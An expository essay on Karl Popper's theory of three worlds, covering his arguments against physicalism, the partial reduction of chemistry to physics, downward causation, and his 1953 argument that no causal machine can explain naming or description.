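# Popper's Three Worlds: Physical Things, Minds and the Products of Thought

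## What Popper's three worlds are

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher best known for his account of scientific method, divided the universe into three worlds. World 1 is the physical world. World 2 is the world of minds, meaning everything that people and animals feel, think and experience. World 3 holds the products of human thought, such as theories, stories, laws and symphonies. Popper held that all three are real and distinct, and that they affect one another. His claim about World 3 is the unusual one, because it treats a theory as something separate from both the thoughts in a person's head and the ink on a page.

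Popper came to this view late. He grew up in Vienna and was a schoolteacher there around the time of *Logik der Forschung* (1934), in which he argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He moved to New Zealand in 1937 and to the London School of Economics in 1946, where he taught until 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, most people now rank him among the greatest philosophers of science of the twentieth century. John Watkins, a former pupil and colleague, writes in his memoir *Karl Raimund Popper* (1997) that the relation of mind and body was one of Popper's oldest concerns, but that the newer question of how minds relate to World 3 tended to displace it.

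### The definitions

In *Three Worlds*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, Popper (1978) gives a short and fairly complete statement of the three worlds. He puts stones, stars, plants and animals into World 1, along with radiation and other forms of physical energy. A living brain is therefore a World 1 object.

World 2 contains feelings of pain and pleasure, thoughts, decisions, perceptions and observations. Popper also includes dreams, subconscious experiences and the consciousness of animals. He gives World 2 special moral weight because human suffering belongs to it.

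Popper's World 3 contains languages, tales and religious myths, scientific conjectures, mathematical constructions, songs, symphonies, paintings and sculptures, as well as aeroplanes and airports. His specific examples include the American Constitution, Shakespeare's *Hamlet* and *The Tempest*, and Newton's theory of gravitation.

Thoughts appear in World 2 and theories in World 3, which looks like counting the same thing twice. The trouble is that "thought" has two meanings. It can mean an act of thinking, or it can mean what somebody thinks, which Popper calls the thought content. His example is Leonardo da Vinci's idea that somebody could build a machine to fly as birds do. Leonardo had this thought many times. Each occasion was a different event in his mind, with its own date and place, and all those events belong to World 2. What they had in common was their content, and that belongs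 to World 3. A good translator tries to keep the content fixed while changing every word. Contents can also contradict one another or follow from one another, whereas, as Popper, in *Unended Quest*, his autobiography, points out, one man's mental processes cannot contradict another's. They can only disturb him, comfort him, remind him of something or lead him to act. (Popper builds a distinction between subjective and objective knowledge on the same footing: a state of someone's mind on one side, problems, theories and arguments as such on the other.)

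A product of thought does not have to be true or good to belong to World 3. Newton's and Einstein's theories both belong to it, even though they contradict each other, and so do bad novels and failed proofs.

Popper drew the boundary of World 3 differently at different times. He started from the "statements in themselves" that the logician Bernard Bolzano (1781–1848) had treated as separate from anyone's thinking of them. Popper recalls that he then had to add problems and arguments, especially critical ones. He still excluded concepts and their meanings, because he did not want to be taken for a follower of Plato. In his Amsterdam lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) described World 3 as the objective contents of thought, especially those of science, poetry and works of art. By 1978 he also included airports. Most of his arguments rely on theories, which every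 version includes, so the shifting boundary does little to weaken them. It matters more when deciding whether an aeroplane itself belongs to World 3 or only its design does.

In Amsterdam, Popper said that his third world had much in common with Plato's theory of Forms, the perfect and unchanging patterns that Plato placed behind the things we see, but that it most closely resembled the "objective contents of thought" of the German logician Gottlob Frege. Unlike Plato's eternal Forms, Popper's World 3 is made by human beings, and he compares it to a spider's web.

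Popper asked his audience not to take the word "world" too seriously and called it "merely a matter of convenience". He said one could count the worlds differently, distinguish more than three, or not count them at all. In the 1978 lecture, he remarks that World 1 divides into living and non-living things, and that one could easily separate a world of science from worlds of fiction, music, art and engineering. He keeps them together for simplicity. So it is no objection to Popper that the number three is arbitrary. He did insist that contents differ from both physical things and mental events, and that they affect both.

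### One book in many editions

A World 3 object, such as a theory or a play, has no weight or location. People encounter it through a physical object or event, which Popper calls an *embodiment*.

Popper uses books to explain the difference between World 1 and World 3. Volume one of his own set of Shakespeare is a physical object on a particular shelf, so it belongs to World 1. But people also speak of "one and the same book" when the copies hardly resemble each other. Editions of the Bible differ enormously in size, paper and typeface, but they are all copies of one book if they contain the same sequence of sentences. Because there are many physical volumes and only one book, the book cannot be any of the volumes. It is the World 3 object that they all embody. Philosophers often draw a similar distinction between "types" and "tokens". The word "banana" contains three tokens of a single type,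 the letter *a*.

Popper treats books as the same if they contain the same sequence of sentences. Later in the same lecture, he identifies a theory by whatever survives a reasonably good translation. The two tests give different results for a German *Hamlet*, which has none of Shakespeare's sentences but much of his content. Popper does not reconcile them, and perhaps he does not need to, since wording matters to the identity of a play but not to that of Newton's theory.

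A performance embodies *Hamlet* as well, in a different way from a printed copy. A piece of music has more kinds of embodiment still: the composer's manuscript, printed scores, performances, recordings, and the traces that the music has left in the brains of musicians who know it. Popper calls these brain traces "engrams" and thinks them particularly important. They are World 1 objects, like the discs and the scores. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among his examples of World 3 objects, but in the lecture they are embodiments.)

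Popper says that Michelangelo's *Dying Slave* is both a block of marble and a creation of Michelangelo's mind, so it belongs to both World 1 and World 3. Because a statue has only one physical carrier, it makes little practical difference whether one says that the marble *is* the work or *embodies* it. The difference is easier to see with *Hamlet*, because burning a copy destroys a World 1 object but leaves the play as it was.

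Some World 3 objects have no embodiment. Popper mentions lost books, which scholars still search for and which continued to have influence. His more serious example is the series of whole numbers, which never ends, so nothing physical could hold all of it.

### How the worlds arose, and how they act on one another

Popper numbered the worlds in the order they appeared. At first there was only World 1. Life arose within it, conscious experience arose from living organisms, and the products of the human mind arose from conscious experience. Popper calls each step an *emergence*, meaning that something new appeared that nobody could have predicted or fully explained from what existed before.

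Each newcomer then changed the world it came from. Popper's example of this feedback is the atmosphere, which contains so much oxygen because plants put it there. A decade earlier, in *A Realist View of Logic, Physics, and History*, Popper (1966) had made the broader point that living things were born into a physical and chemical world they never made and changed it beyond all recognition. Strictly, this is feedback within World 1, from its living part to the rest.

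Popper discusses how behaviour can affect bodies in his remarks on evolution. He argues that when an animal adopts a new food or habitat, it changes its surroundings and so the selection pressures on its descendants. Woodpeckers, for example, could have come to prefer a new food before they evolved beaks suited to it. He adds that such preferences need not be conscious, so the example involves World 2 only when they are conscious.

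Popper was most interested in the feedback from World 3 to World 2, in which the products of our minds do much to shape those minds. A child who learns a language, which is a World 3 object, becomes a different sort of thinker. Popper says that even the idea of being the same self yesterday, today and tomorrow depends on a theory of time. He also held that World 3 objects have properties that nobody gave them and that people must discover, which he called their *autonomy*.

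Not every pair of worlds can interact directly. Worlds 1 and 2 can: a blow to the head stops experience, and a decision moves an arm. Worlds 2 and 3 can, as when somebody grasps a theory or finds a mistake in it. But Worlds 1 and 3 affect each other only through a mind. A plan for a harbour can lead to a harbour, but somebody has to understand it first, and to people who cannot read it the plan is worthless. The scheme is a chain:

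World 1 ↔ World 2 ↔ World 3

It follows that no world is closed to influence from the others, so Popper had to deny the causal closure of physics, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If a theory can change the landscape through an engineer's mind, physical causes alone do not account for the change.

Popper's language varies on how active World 3 is. In Michigan he said that the great change in our material surroundings over the previous hundred years had "originated" in our theories, which have, "metaphorically speaking", a kind of life of their own. Yet when someone at his 1969 Emory University lectures asked whether World 3 ever initiates anything, he answered, "I don't think so." Watkins, who reports the reply, thought that Popper sometimes sounded almost like Hegel, the philosopher for whom spirit drives history. The cautious answer fits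 better with the rule that World 3 affects the physical world only through minds. A theory in a book has no effect until someone reads it and its content affects what that person does next.

### Physicalists and dualists

Popper used the three worlds to argue against physicalists and dualists. A *physicalist*, or materialist, thinks that only physical things exist. A *dualist*, in Popper's usage, thinks that only physical things and minds exist.

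In the Michigan lecture Popper states the physicalist and dualist positions at some length, using Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as his example. The same arguments apply to *Hamlet*. The physicalist grants that there are printed copies, performances, and brains in a state that leads people to say "Ah, *Hamlet*" when they hear a line from it. People talk as if there were also a play over and above all these, but the physicalist denies that there is. Popper's physicalist friends called belief in such a thing hypostatization, which means treating a fiction as a thing. The dualist agrees with nearly all of this, but says the physicalist has left out the experience of watching the play, which is why people go to see it.

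Many philosophers prefer a milder physicalism. On this view plays and minds may exist, but the physical facts fix all the facts about them, so that nothing about a play could have been different unless something physical had been different too. The physicalist in the Michigan lecture holds the blunter view, so an argument that works against him may not work against the milder one.

Popper's use of "dualist" can mislead, because he sided with the dualists on the older question of mind and body. He believed that both are real and act on each other, a position known as interactionism. Watkins calls him at heart a follower of Descartes on this point. Popper says that mind-body dualism is nearer the truth than materialism, but that "dualism is not enough". He also told his audience that he could not refute either opponent, only challenge them by offering and defending a third view.

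### Three claims about reduction

To *reduce* one thing to another is to show that the second fully explains the first, or that the first is nothing but the second. Popper opposed reductionism throughout his later work. But "reductionism" covers at least three separate claims, and an argument against one may not count against the others.

Popper rejected the claim that physics could in principle explain everything that chemistry and biology explain, but he conceded a great deal to physics. He thought people would probably one day make living things out of non-living ones, and he conjectured that every biological process has a physical process matching it in detail. He argued that biology would not reduce to physics even if both were true. Organisms have problems, such as how to survive and reproduce, and he held that no physical or chemical theory can explain how a new problem comes into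 being. Making a thing is also different from explaining it. Our ability to produce a chemical compound by physical means does not by itself give us a physical theory of the chemical bond.

Physicalism, the claim that only physical things exist, does not require that biology be reducible to physics. A philosopher may believe that a bird consists only of atoms and still doubt that anybody could derive the facts about birdsong from atomic physics. The derivation might be too long for any mind, or biology might group things in ways that match nothing in physics.

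The last claim is about whether we can explain what people think, write and compose from their behaviour, psychology or brains, without mentioning the content of the work. Popper draws a comparison with biology, where one can study how wasps behave when they build a nest, or study the nest itself, including its materials, shape and use. He thinks questions about the nest are more fundamental. Similarly, he thinks we learn more about how scientists work by studying their theories than we learn about the theories by watching scientists work.

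One of Popper's illustrations is a remark by the logician Arend Heyting. Heyting said that if recursive functions (roughly, those that a step-by-step procedure can compute) had been invented earlier, L. E. J. Brouwer might never have formed his idea of a "choice sequence". This explains what Brouwer did by the state of a mathematical problem at the time, rather than by his brain or temperament. For Popper, that problem situation is a World 3 object that helps to explain an event in World 2.

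A physicalist could accept this explanation. Even if Brouwer was made entirely of atoms, a historian might need to describe the problem he was working on to explain why he did what he did. A dualist could reject the explanation and insist that the thinker's psychology explains everything. So Popper could be right about how to explain a mathematician's work and wrong about what exists, or the other way round.

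Popper wanted to distinguish the three worlds as sharply as possible before asking whether World 3 may in some sense be "reduced" to World 2, and World 2 perhaps to World 1.

### The texts

Popper waited before publishing on World 3. For a long time, Popper writes, he was doubtful about its standing, and he published nothing until he had concluded that its contents were more or less as real as tables and chairs. (By "real" he meant, roughly, able to affect physical things, directly or indirectly.) That helps to explain the gap between his early work and the lectures of the 1960s. The University of Klagenfurt's *The Writings of Karl Popper* (2019) gives the dates and places of most of the texts that matter here:

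- **1934:** *Logik der Forschung*, in English *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959).
- **1953:** "Language and the Body-Mind Problem", a paper for the International Congress of Philosophy in Brussels.
- **1965:** "Of Clouds and Clocks", a lecture on rationality and human freedom at Washington University, in print the next year.
- **1967:** *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, the Amsterdam lecture, in print in 1968.
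- **1968:** "On the Theory of the Objective Mind".
- **1972:** *Objective Knowledge*, a collection that includes the texts of 1965, 1967 and 1968.
- **1977:** *The Self and Its Brain*, written with the neurophysiologist John Eccles.
- **1978:** *Three Worlds*, the Tanner Lecture at Michigan, on 7 April.
- **1990–1994:** *A World of Propensities* (1990), two collections of essays and addresses (1992 and 1994), and *Knowledge and the Body-Mind Problem* (1994), which prints the Emory lectures of 1969.

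In *Objective Knowledge*, an essay on Popper's 1972 book, David Miller places the book at the start of Popper's last major phase, from his retirement to his death.

In the Amsterdam lecture Popper speaks of the "third world". He later switched to "World 1", "World 2" and "World 3", which Eccles had suggested by 1970. Popper noted the change in his autobiography when the book was already in proof. He gives no reason there, though "third world" had by then acquired a well-known political meaning. Frege, in a paper of 1918, had called his own realm of thoughts *das dritte Reich*, a phrase that later became a name for Nazi Germany.

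Routledge reissued Popper's *Objective Knowledge* (2026) in its Classics series, with a new introduction by Jeremy Shearmur, one of Popper's former research assistants. The paperback came out on 16 February.

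## Chemistry and physics: what a successful reduction leaves unexplained

Chemistry is a hard case for anyone who opposes reductionism, because physicists have explained so much of it. Popper discussed it in "Scientific Reduction and the Essential Incompleteness of All Science". The essay appeared in Ayala and Dobzhansky's *Studies in the Philosophy of Biology* (1974), the proceedings of a September 1972 conference in Bellagio, Italy, and later in Popper's book *The Open Universe*, with a companion piece, "Further Remarks on Reduction". Popper argued that even in chemistry something remained unexplained, then turned to life, consciousness and human creativity.

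### Reduction as a method and as a philosophy

Popper thought that no success in science was greater than a successful reduction, according to *Granice redukcji*, a Polish study of the two essays (Poczobut, 2014). A reduction explains something unfamiliar by something already known, and so simplifies our picture of the world. One of his model cases was Newton's theory, from which physicists could derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. Popper therefore thought that scientists should keep trying to reduce one field to another, and that they learned a good deal even when they failed.

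Philosophical reductionism is the further belief that all these attempts must eventually succeed. Popper called this belief a dogma because nobody knows that they must, and he also thought it was false.

Popper examined the history of reduction rather than starting from a definition. Descartes tried to explain all physical events by the shapes of bodies and the pushes they give one another. That attempt ended with Newton's theory of gravity, which acts across empty space. Newton's followers took his theory to be final, but physicists could not explain electricity and magnetism with it, and some tried instead to explain mechanics by electromagnetism. Popper quotes Einstein as saying in 1922 that electrons and protons were nothing but condensations of the electromagnetic field. Ten years later James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge. This history is a good reason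 to distrust claims to have found the final theory, but a weaker reason to think that none exists.

### What quantum theory explained

Chemists in the 1860s arranged the known elements in order of atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for example, are all soft metals that react with water. The periodic table puts such elements in the same column, but for decades nobody knew why the pattern existed.

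The explanation came from quantum mechanics, which describes the state of each electron in an atom with four numbers. The first, *n*, gives the electron's shell. The second, *l*, can be any whole number from 0 to *n* − 1, and each value of *l* allows 2*l* + 1 values of the third. The fourth, spin, has two values. Under Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, no two electrons in an atom can share all four numbers. The possible combinations for shell *n* add up to 2*n*², so the first four shells have room for 2, 8, 18 and 32 electrons. These are also the lengths of the rows in the periodic table. Elements in one column behave alike because their outermost electrons are arranged similarly.

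Popper remembered the excitement over element 72, hafnium. Niels Bohr's theory implied that it would resemble zirconium rather than the rare earths, and chemists in Copenhagen found it in zirconium ore. It seemed to Popper at the time that physicists had reduced chemistry to atomic theory. But Bohr had drawn up his 1913 table of electron arrangements by working backwards from what chemists already knew, as the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri points out in *The Changing Views of a Philosopher of Chemistry*. Scerri thinks the case for reduction became much stronger after Pauli introduced the fourth quantum number in 1924.

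In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London gave the first quantum account of the chemical bond, explaining how two hydrogen atoms hold together. If their electrons have opposite spins, both can spend much of their time between the two nuclei, which lowers the energy of the pair. Heitler wrote to London that they could now "eat Chemistry with a spoon". Two years later Paul Dirac declared that physicists knew all the laws needed for chemistry and that the only obstacle was the difficulty of solving the equations. The physicist Eugene Wigner used to tease Heitler by asking which compounds of nitrogen and hydrogen he would predict, and Heitler, who knew no chemistry, could not answer.

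### The history of the elements

Popper was willing to grant physics a complete theory of the chemical bond. He still thought the reduction of chemistry to physics would be incomplete, because a full explanation of the periodic table must also say how the elements came to exist. Heavy nuclei formed from lighter ones, and ultimately from hydrogen. In a 1977 lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, he spoke of "the emergence of heavy atomic nuclei in the centre of big stars". Marciszewski's *Karl Popper o ewolucji i cudzie emergencji* quotes the passage in English.

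Popper described this in terms of *propensities*, tendencies of a physical situation to produce different outcomes with certain probabilities. Hydrogen has a propensity to turn into heavier elements, but does so only under conditions that are rare in the universe. A chemist who explains gold by the structure of its atoms takes for granted a cosmic history that produces gold. Popper therefore concluded that chemistry reduces at best to a physics that already includes cosmology and emergent properties.

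This conflates the question of why gold behaves as it does, given that its nucleus has 79 protons, with the question of why there is any gold. Newton's theory explains why planets move in ellipses without explaining why the Sun has planets, yet Popper counted the derivation of Kepler's laws as a success. By that standard, leaving the origin of gold unexplained does not count against the reduction of its chemistry. The study of how stars make elements is also a branch of physics, so if the reduction of chemistry leaves only more physics to explain, that poses little threat to physicalism.

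Popper has a better point about chance. If the laws of nature give only probabilities, even someone who knew them all might be unable to deduce what happened. Scientific American's *Historical contingency and the futility of reductionism* makes a similar case from biochemistry. Living things build their proteins from alpha amino acids, and chemists can think of reasons why these were suitable, but they could probably find as many reasons against them. A list of everything that might have happened would not explain why this did. This is a real limit on explanation, but it also applies within physics, where nobody can deduce from quantum mechanics when a particular uranium atom will decay.

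### Numbers and sets

Popper also considered reduction within mathematics, where one might expect it to work perfectly. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets. Zero is the empty set, 1 is the set whose only member is 0, 2 is the set whose members are 0 and 1, and so on. Every statement about whole numbers then becomes a statement about sets, so arithmetic seems to be just a part of set theory.

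Popper thought such reductions ran into serious logical trouble. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statement unprovable, so long as a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms. A stronger system of the same kind may prove that statement, but it will leave other truths unprovable. Numbers can still be defined as sets, but no such system of axioms about sets is enough to prove every truth about numbers.

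Popper extended the incompleteness of arithmetic to science in general. He argued that physics must also be incomplete because it uses arithmetic, and that no future discovery will change that. If all scientific knowledge is incomplete, he reasoned, nobody can reduce the whole of it to one fundamental theory. He compared trying to explain everything to drawing a map of the room you are sitting in. The map must include itself, and that smaller map must include a still smaller one, so you can never finish.

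The conclusion does not follow for chemistry. Reducing chemistry to physics requires deriving the laws of chemistry from the laws of physics, not settling every question about whole numbers. Every law of chemistry could follow from physics even if both sciences contained the same unprovable arithmetic. Poczobut himself says that reduction in mathematics is far more complicated than Popper suggests. The map is a better argument against the idea that anyone could possess a complete description of a world that contains the description.

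### From chemistry to life and mind

Popper concluded from these cases that a reduction is complete only if physics can define every concept of the higher science and yield all its laws. He took any concepts or laws that physics could not supply as a sign that something new had emerged in the world.

Popper agreed with the biologist Jacques Monod that quantum mechanics is not enough to understand chemistry, nor chemistry enough to understand biology. He thought that life on Earth had arisen through a very unlikely combination of accidents and might be unique. But he did not think that living things broke any physical law. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder grows in an isolated system, but an organism is not isolated. It takes in energy and passes disorder to its surroundings, so it can become more orderly itself. Physics therefore allows for life, and molecular biology explains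 a good part of it, but Popper believed that neither could account for the novelty of what evolution produced.

Popper's next step was consciousness, which he regarded as a product of the brain that helps animals regulate their behaviour. He rejected the theory that a conscious state *is* a brain state. The comparison with chemistry is weakest at this step. Once we know how the electrons in sodium are arranged, its reaction with water is no longer puzzling. But many philosophers think we could know everything about the nerve cells involved in a toothache and still wonder why it hurts. If they are right, consciousness leaves a much deeper gap than chemistry does, and Popper would have done better to argue from it directly.

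Popper's argument about human creativity relied on World 3. What people think depends partly on problems and truths that they did not choose, such as whether a proof is valid. Popper claimed that this autonomous part of World 3 plainly does not reduce to World 1. Since World 2 depends partly on World 3, he concluded that World 2 does not reduce to World 1 either. He took the same view of the emergence of the self. He also called a universe that contains life creative in the sense in which great poets, musicians and mathematicians are creative. The argument about World 3 uses almost nothing from chemistry and depends entirely on whether World 3 has the autonomy that Popper claimed for it.

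### Ants' jaws and downward causation

Popper held that new levels affect the levels from which they arose. This is *downward causation*, the action of a whole on its parts. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in *'Downward Causation' in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* (1974), in the same Bellagio volume. Campbell had drawn on Popper in his theory of knowledge, which treats guesses and refutations as a kind of natural selection.

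Campbell's example, retold in Counterbalance's *Downward Causation*, was the jaw of a worker ant or termite. The jaw suits its work, such as gnawing wood or carrying seeds, as well as an engineer could wish. A biochemist can explain how the insect's genes lead its cells to make the proteins in the jaw, but the mechanics of levers are part of the explanation of why it has those genes and not others. Ancestors whose jaws gripped well left more offspring, so the mechanics of whole jaws helped to determine which molecules their descendants carry. Campbell therefore thought the biochemical account was necessary but incomplete.

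A physicalist can accept all this. The jaws involved in the selection belonged to earlier insects and the molecules belong to later ones, so no jaw rearranges its own atoms. Hodgson (2011), in *Downward Causation*, counts Campbell's version among the weaker ones for this sort of reason. A star is an even simpler example. Its weight squeezes the nuclei at its centre until they fuse, so in a sense the whole star acts on its parts, but that weight is only the combined gravity of all its particles.

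In the stronger version, a whole has powers that its parts, and the laws governing them, do not account for. Chemistry once supplied the best example. John Stuart Mill, in a passage that Information Philosopher reprints, remarked that water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. In the 1920s the philosopher C. D. Broad suggested that special forces might act only when atoms formed certain arrangements, and chemical bonding was his main case. Then Heitler and London explained the bond using ordinary electrical forces and quantum mechanics. Scerri (2007), in *The Ambiguity of Reduction*, reports Brian McLaughlin's verdict that their explanation left no room for Broad's forces.

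Popper needed the stronger version for the mind, because he denied causal closure. Neither the ants nor the stars supply it.

### Could the physical facts still fix everything?

The milder kind of physicalist can grant that physics leaves some things unexplained and still hold that the physical facts fix all the others. This relation is called *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. If chemical facts supervene on physical facts, two samples that are exactly alike physically must also be alike chemically. The reverse need not hold, just as two glasses of water can have the same temperature although their molecules are moving differently.

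Hendry's *Reduction, Emergence and Physicalism* gives two reasons why people take physics to be more basic than chemistry. Wholes seem to depend on their parts, and physical laws apply to everything, while the laws of other sciences apply only to some things. Both reasons could hold even if nobody could work out chemistry from physics.

Most of Popper's argument is compatible with supervenience, the doctrine that two physically identical situations cannot differ in any other respect. Suppose that two uranium atoms are in exactly the same state and that one of them decays into thorium. Nobody could have predicted which one would decay, and a new chemical element has appeared. But the two atoms now differ physically as well, since one nucleus has lost two protons. Popper's appeal to Gödel's theorem is also compatible with supervenience. A statement about numbers can be true although a given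 set of axioms does not prove it, and in the same way the physical facts could settle a chemical question that no physicist could ever answer. To refute supervenience, Popper would need a counterexample, and the 1974 essay contains none. His own conjecture that a physical process matches every biological one comes close to supervenience for living things.

Yet supervenience gives a physicalist less than it seems to, because it means only that two sets of facts go together and doesn't explain why. Someone who thinks a special law of nature connects certain brain states with pain can agree that pain never differs without a difference in the brain, and still believe that pain is something over and above the brain. Arithmetic is a clearer example. There are infinitely many prime numbers however the atoms are arranged. Since this fact can't differ at all, it can't differ without a physical difference.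 It therefore supervenes on physics, but nobody would say that the atoms explain it. So a physicalist who wants to show that minds or theories are nothing over and above matter has to offer more than supervenience, and Popper was entitled to ask for more.

### What philosophers of chemistry think now

Philosophers of chemistry mostly agree with Popper that chemistry has not been fully reduced to physics, though usually for different reasons. Scerri (1998), in *Popper's naturalized approach to the reduction of chemistry*, praised Popper for judging reduction much as scientists do. Scerri's own test is how much of chemistry one can calculate from the principles of quantum mechanics without using the known answer as an input.

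For years he thought the periodic table failed this test. The shells hold 2, 8, 18 and 32 electrons, but the rows of the table have 2, 8, 8, 18, 18, 32 and 32 elements. Chemists get the right sequence from the Madelung rule, under which electrons first fill the states with the lowest *n* + *l*. Scerri argued that nobody had derived this rule from quantum mechanics.

Scerri changed his mind after reading the theoretical chemist Eugen Schwarz. The rule does not give the order in which most atoms fill, although nearly all textbooks say it does. In scandium, for example, electrons occupy the 3d state before the 4s state, the opposite of what the rule says. About twenty elements, including chromium, also have outer electrons arranged differently from what the rule predicts. These elements no longer look like brute exceptions if one averages over the possible energy levels of each arrangement,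 which Scerri considers more relevant to atoms in compounds. The energies of two arrangements then cross partway along the row, and calculations from first principles show nearly the same crossing. Scerri withdrew his old objection with the words "I was wrong." He now thinks of reduction as a direction rather than a goal. His retraction removes the best-known reason for thinking that quantum mechanics had failed here, though it does not by itself prove in general that the row lengths must repeat.

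The shape of molecules is now the more disputed case. To calculate a molecule's properties, chemists usually treat its nuclei as fixed while the much lighter electrons move around them. Scerri finds in *Philosophy of Chemistry* that, for the simplest case of two protons and one electron, this method gives an energy within about 1 per cent of the measured value. Critics object that the method assumes the molecule's shape instead of deriving it. Scerri replies that chemists repeat the calculation for many distances between the nuclei and look for the lowest energy, and that some calculations work without treating the nuclei as fixed.

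He takes another objection more seriously. Ordinary alcohol and dimethyl ether consist of the same atoms, two carbon, six hydrogen and one oxygen, joined in different ways. If one lists only the particles and the forces between them, the basic equation is the same for both substances. The objection is that this equation alone does not explain what makes one molecule alcohol and another ether. Some philosophers think that interaction with the surroundings determines which it is, but the details of that proposal remain controversial. Hendry argues that chemistry may contain strong emergence, with downward causation, and that the prospects for this view are at least as good as those for reduction.

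The two molecules differ in the arrangement of their nuclei, which is a physical difference, so the example does not refute supervenience. But it gives Popper a better example of an unexplained residue than the history of the elements does. Molecular shape is a present feature of chemical substances, and a complete reduction would have to explain it from quantum mechanics itself.

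## A machine that names a cat: language and argument

Physicists have not explained the whole of chemistry, but nobody has shown that they never will. Popper made a stronger claim about language. He argued that no physical theory could ever explain how people use words to describe things or to argue. In *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* (Popper, 1953), he rested much of his case on an imaginary machine that says "Mike" whenever a ginger cat appears in front of it.

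Popper wrote the paper after reading *The Sensory Order*, which his friend, the economist Friedrich Hayek, sent him late in 1952. The book proposes a physical basis for the way we classify what we perceive. The philosopher Edward Feser quotes Popper's letters in reply in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2011), an essay on the two men's unpublished papers. Popper wrote that he could not show a causal theory of perception to be impossible, but thought he could show this for a causal theory of human language. He had ten days to finish a paper on it.

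### Four functions of language

Popper's teacher Karl Bühler, a psychologist, distinguished three functions of language by 1918, and Popper added a fourth. An *expression* shows the inner state of whatever produces it, as a cry of pain does. It becomes a *signal* when it sets off a reaction in something else, as a bird's alarm call does. A *description* states how things are. An *argument* gives reasons for or against a view.

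The functions form a hierarchy because each one requires the earlier ones but need not involve the later ones. Someone who points out a contradiction in your opinion is arguing, but he is also describing the opinion, provoking a reply and showing what state he is in.

In *Materialism Criticized*, a chapter of *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), Popper says that description introduces truth and falsity and that argument introduces validity and invalidity. In one of his examples from 1953, a station-master tells a signalman that the train is leaving. A physiologist might trace the sounds back to the station-master's brain, and a behaviourist, who studies only observable behaviour, might follow them forward to the signalman's hand on the lever. Both accounts could be complete even if the train were standing still. To find out whether the message was false, we also need to know what it meant. Similarly,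 an argument can persuade everyone who hears it and still be invalid.

Popper therefore thought that physical theories of language could explain only expression, and behavioural theories only expression and signalling. He called the consequences "disastrous", because propaganda, intimidation and rational argument can all change what people do, and someone who looks only at causes and effects cannot tell them apart.

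He also held that two people might behave identically while one described something and the other merely made the sounds. The difference would lie in what they intended. He answered the objection that an undetectable difference is no difference by pointing out that a forged pound note is still not genuine, even if the forgery is perfect and every trace of the forger's work has vanished.

The boundary between signals and descriptions is not always clear. Even a signal can mislead, as when a traffic light stays red though no cars are coming. Honeybees are harder to classify. When a bee returns, it performs a dance in which the length and direction of the "waggle run" vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. Popper allowed that the dance may convey factual information. He suggested that the descriptive function has a lower half, in which the animal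 cannot give false descriptions. He put the thermograph, a thermometer that records its readings, in the same half, although in 1953 he had said that such an instrument does not describe anything, any more than his pen does.

Popper remarked that the problem of lying does not seem to arise for bees or thermographs. But an honest speaker can still say something false. If a farmer has mown the flowers since a bee left them, her dance sends the other bees to an empty field, and it seems fair to call the dance mistaken although she has not lied. As far as anyone knows, bees cannot doubt a dance or argue against it. That is a good reason to deny them Popper's fourth function of language, argument, but a weaker reason to deny them the third, description.

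### Why the chain from cat to word is not a name

Popper began with a machine that has a lens and a voice. It says "cat" or "dog" when one appears, and sometimes says it is tired. He allowed his opponents to make its behaviour as human as they liked, but said that once we know how the machine works and who designed it, we credit its descriptions to the designer, as we credit a letter to its writer and not to the pen.

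This argument is weak as it stands. If physiologists one day understood a human brain completely, Popper would not conclude that its owner had never described anything. He would say that the owner also has a mind, but a physicalist who thinks the working brain *is* the mind will not accept that this distinguishes the person from the machine.

Popper said he had stronger reasons, and these concern the cat. His argument runs roughly as follows:

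1. If naming is a causal relation, the cat Mike and the word "Mike" must be the two ends of a causal chain.
2. The physical process does not begin with the cat or end with the word. The machine was already in a state of readiness before the cat appeared, and further states follow the word.
3. So it is we who pick out the cat and the word as the ends, and we can do so because we already understand what a name is.
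4. Nobody can explain naming by relying on someone who already understands it.
5. Therefore naming is not a causal relation, and no causal model can amount to it, however complicated.
6. Naming is the simplest way of describing something in words, and arguing requires describing.
7. Therefore no causal physical theory can explain description or argument.

Popper does not state the fourth step. He adds that nothing physical determines whether the name is the whole reaction, only the final "Ike", or some other part of the process. In his view, naming requires some knowledge that "Mike" is by convention this cat's name, and some intention to use it as a name.

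Feser (2008), in *Some brief arguments for dualism, Part V*, describes a fuller causal chain. Somebody flips a switch, a lamp lights up, light bounces off a cat into an observer's eyes, and neurons fire. The observer goes to fetch the cat some milk, drops the bottle, cuts an ankle and kicks the cat. Feser asks why the chain that matters should begin with the cat instead of the switch, and end with one burst of neurons instead of the broken glass. He accepts that the causes are real, but says that only our interests make one event the beginning and another the end. He notes that Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument, apparently without knowing Popper's paper.

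Hayek began a reply to Popper but never finished it. He argued that no causal system can fully explain itself, so a mind made of matter would inevitably find itself mysterious. As Feser says, this doesn't answer Popper's question, which was how a physical system could be *about* anything at all, a property philosophers call *intentionality*. A mind that puzzles over itself is already thinking about something, so it already has the property Popper wanted explained.

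The second step is surely true, since almost any event has earlier causes and later effects. The third is too quick, and looks convincing only if we consider a single occasion. Suppose the machine sees Mike by lamplight, then by daylight, then from behind. The light reaching the lens is different each time, while the cat and the word stay the same. This is true whether or not anybody is interested in it, and it makes the cat a better candidate for what "Mike" stands for than any pattern of light.

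It does not settle the matter, though, because the machine says "Mike" to every ginger cat. We cannot tell from its behaviour whether "Mike" is the name of one cat, which the machine misapplies to others, or a general word for ginger cats. To call any of its responses a mistake, we need a standard of correct use, and a list of causes and effects does not provide one. This difficulty is more serious than the missing ends of the chain, and Popper does not mention it, although his own example raises it.

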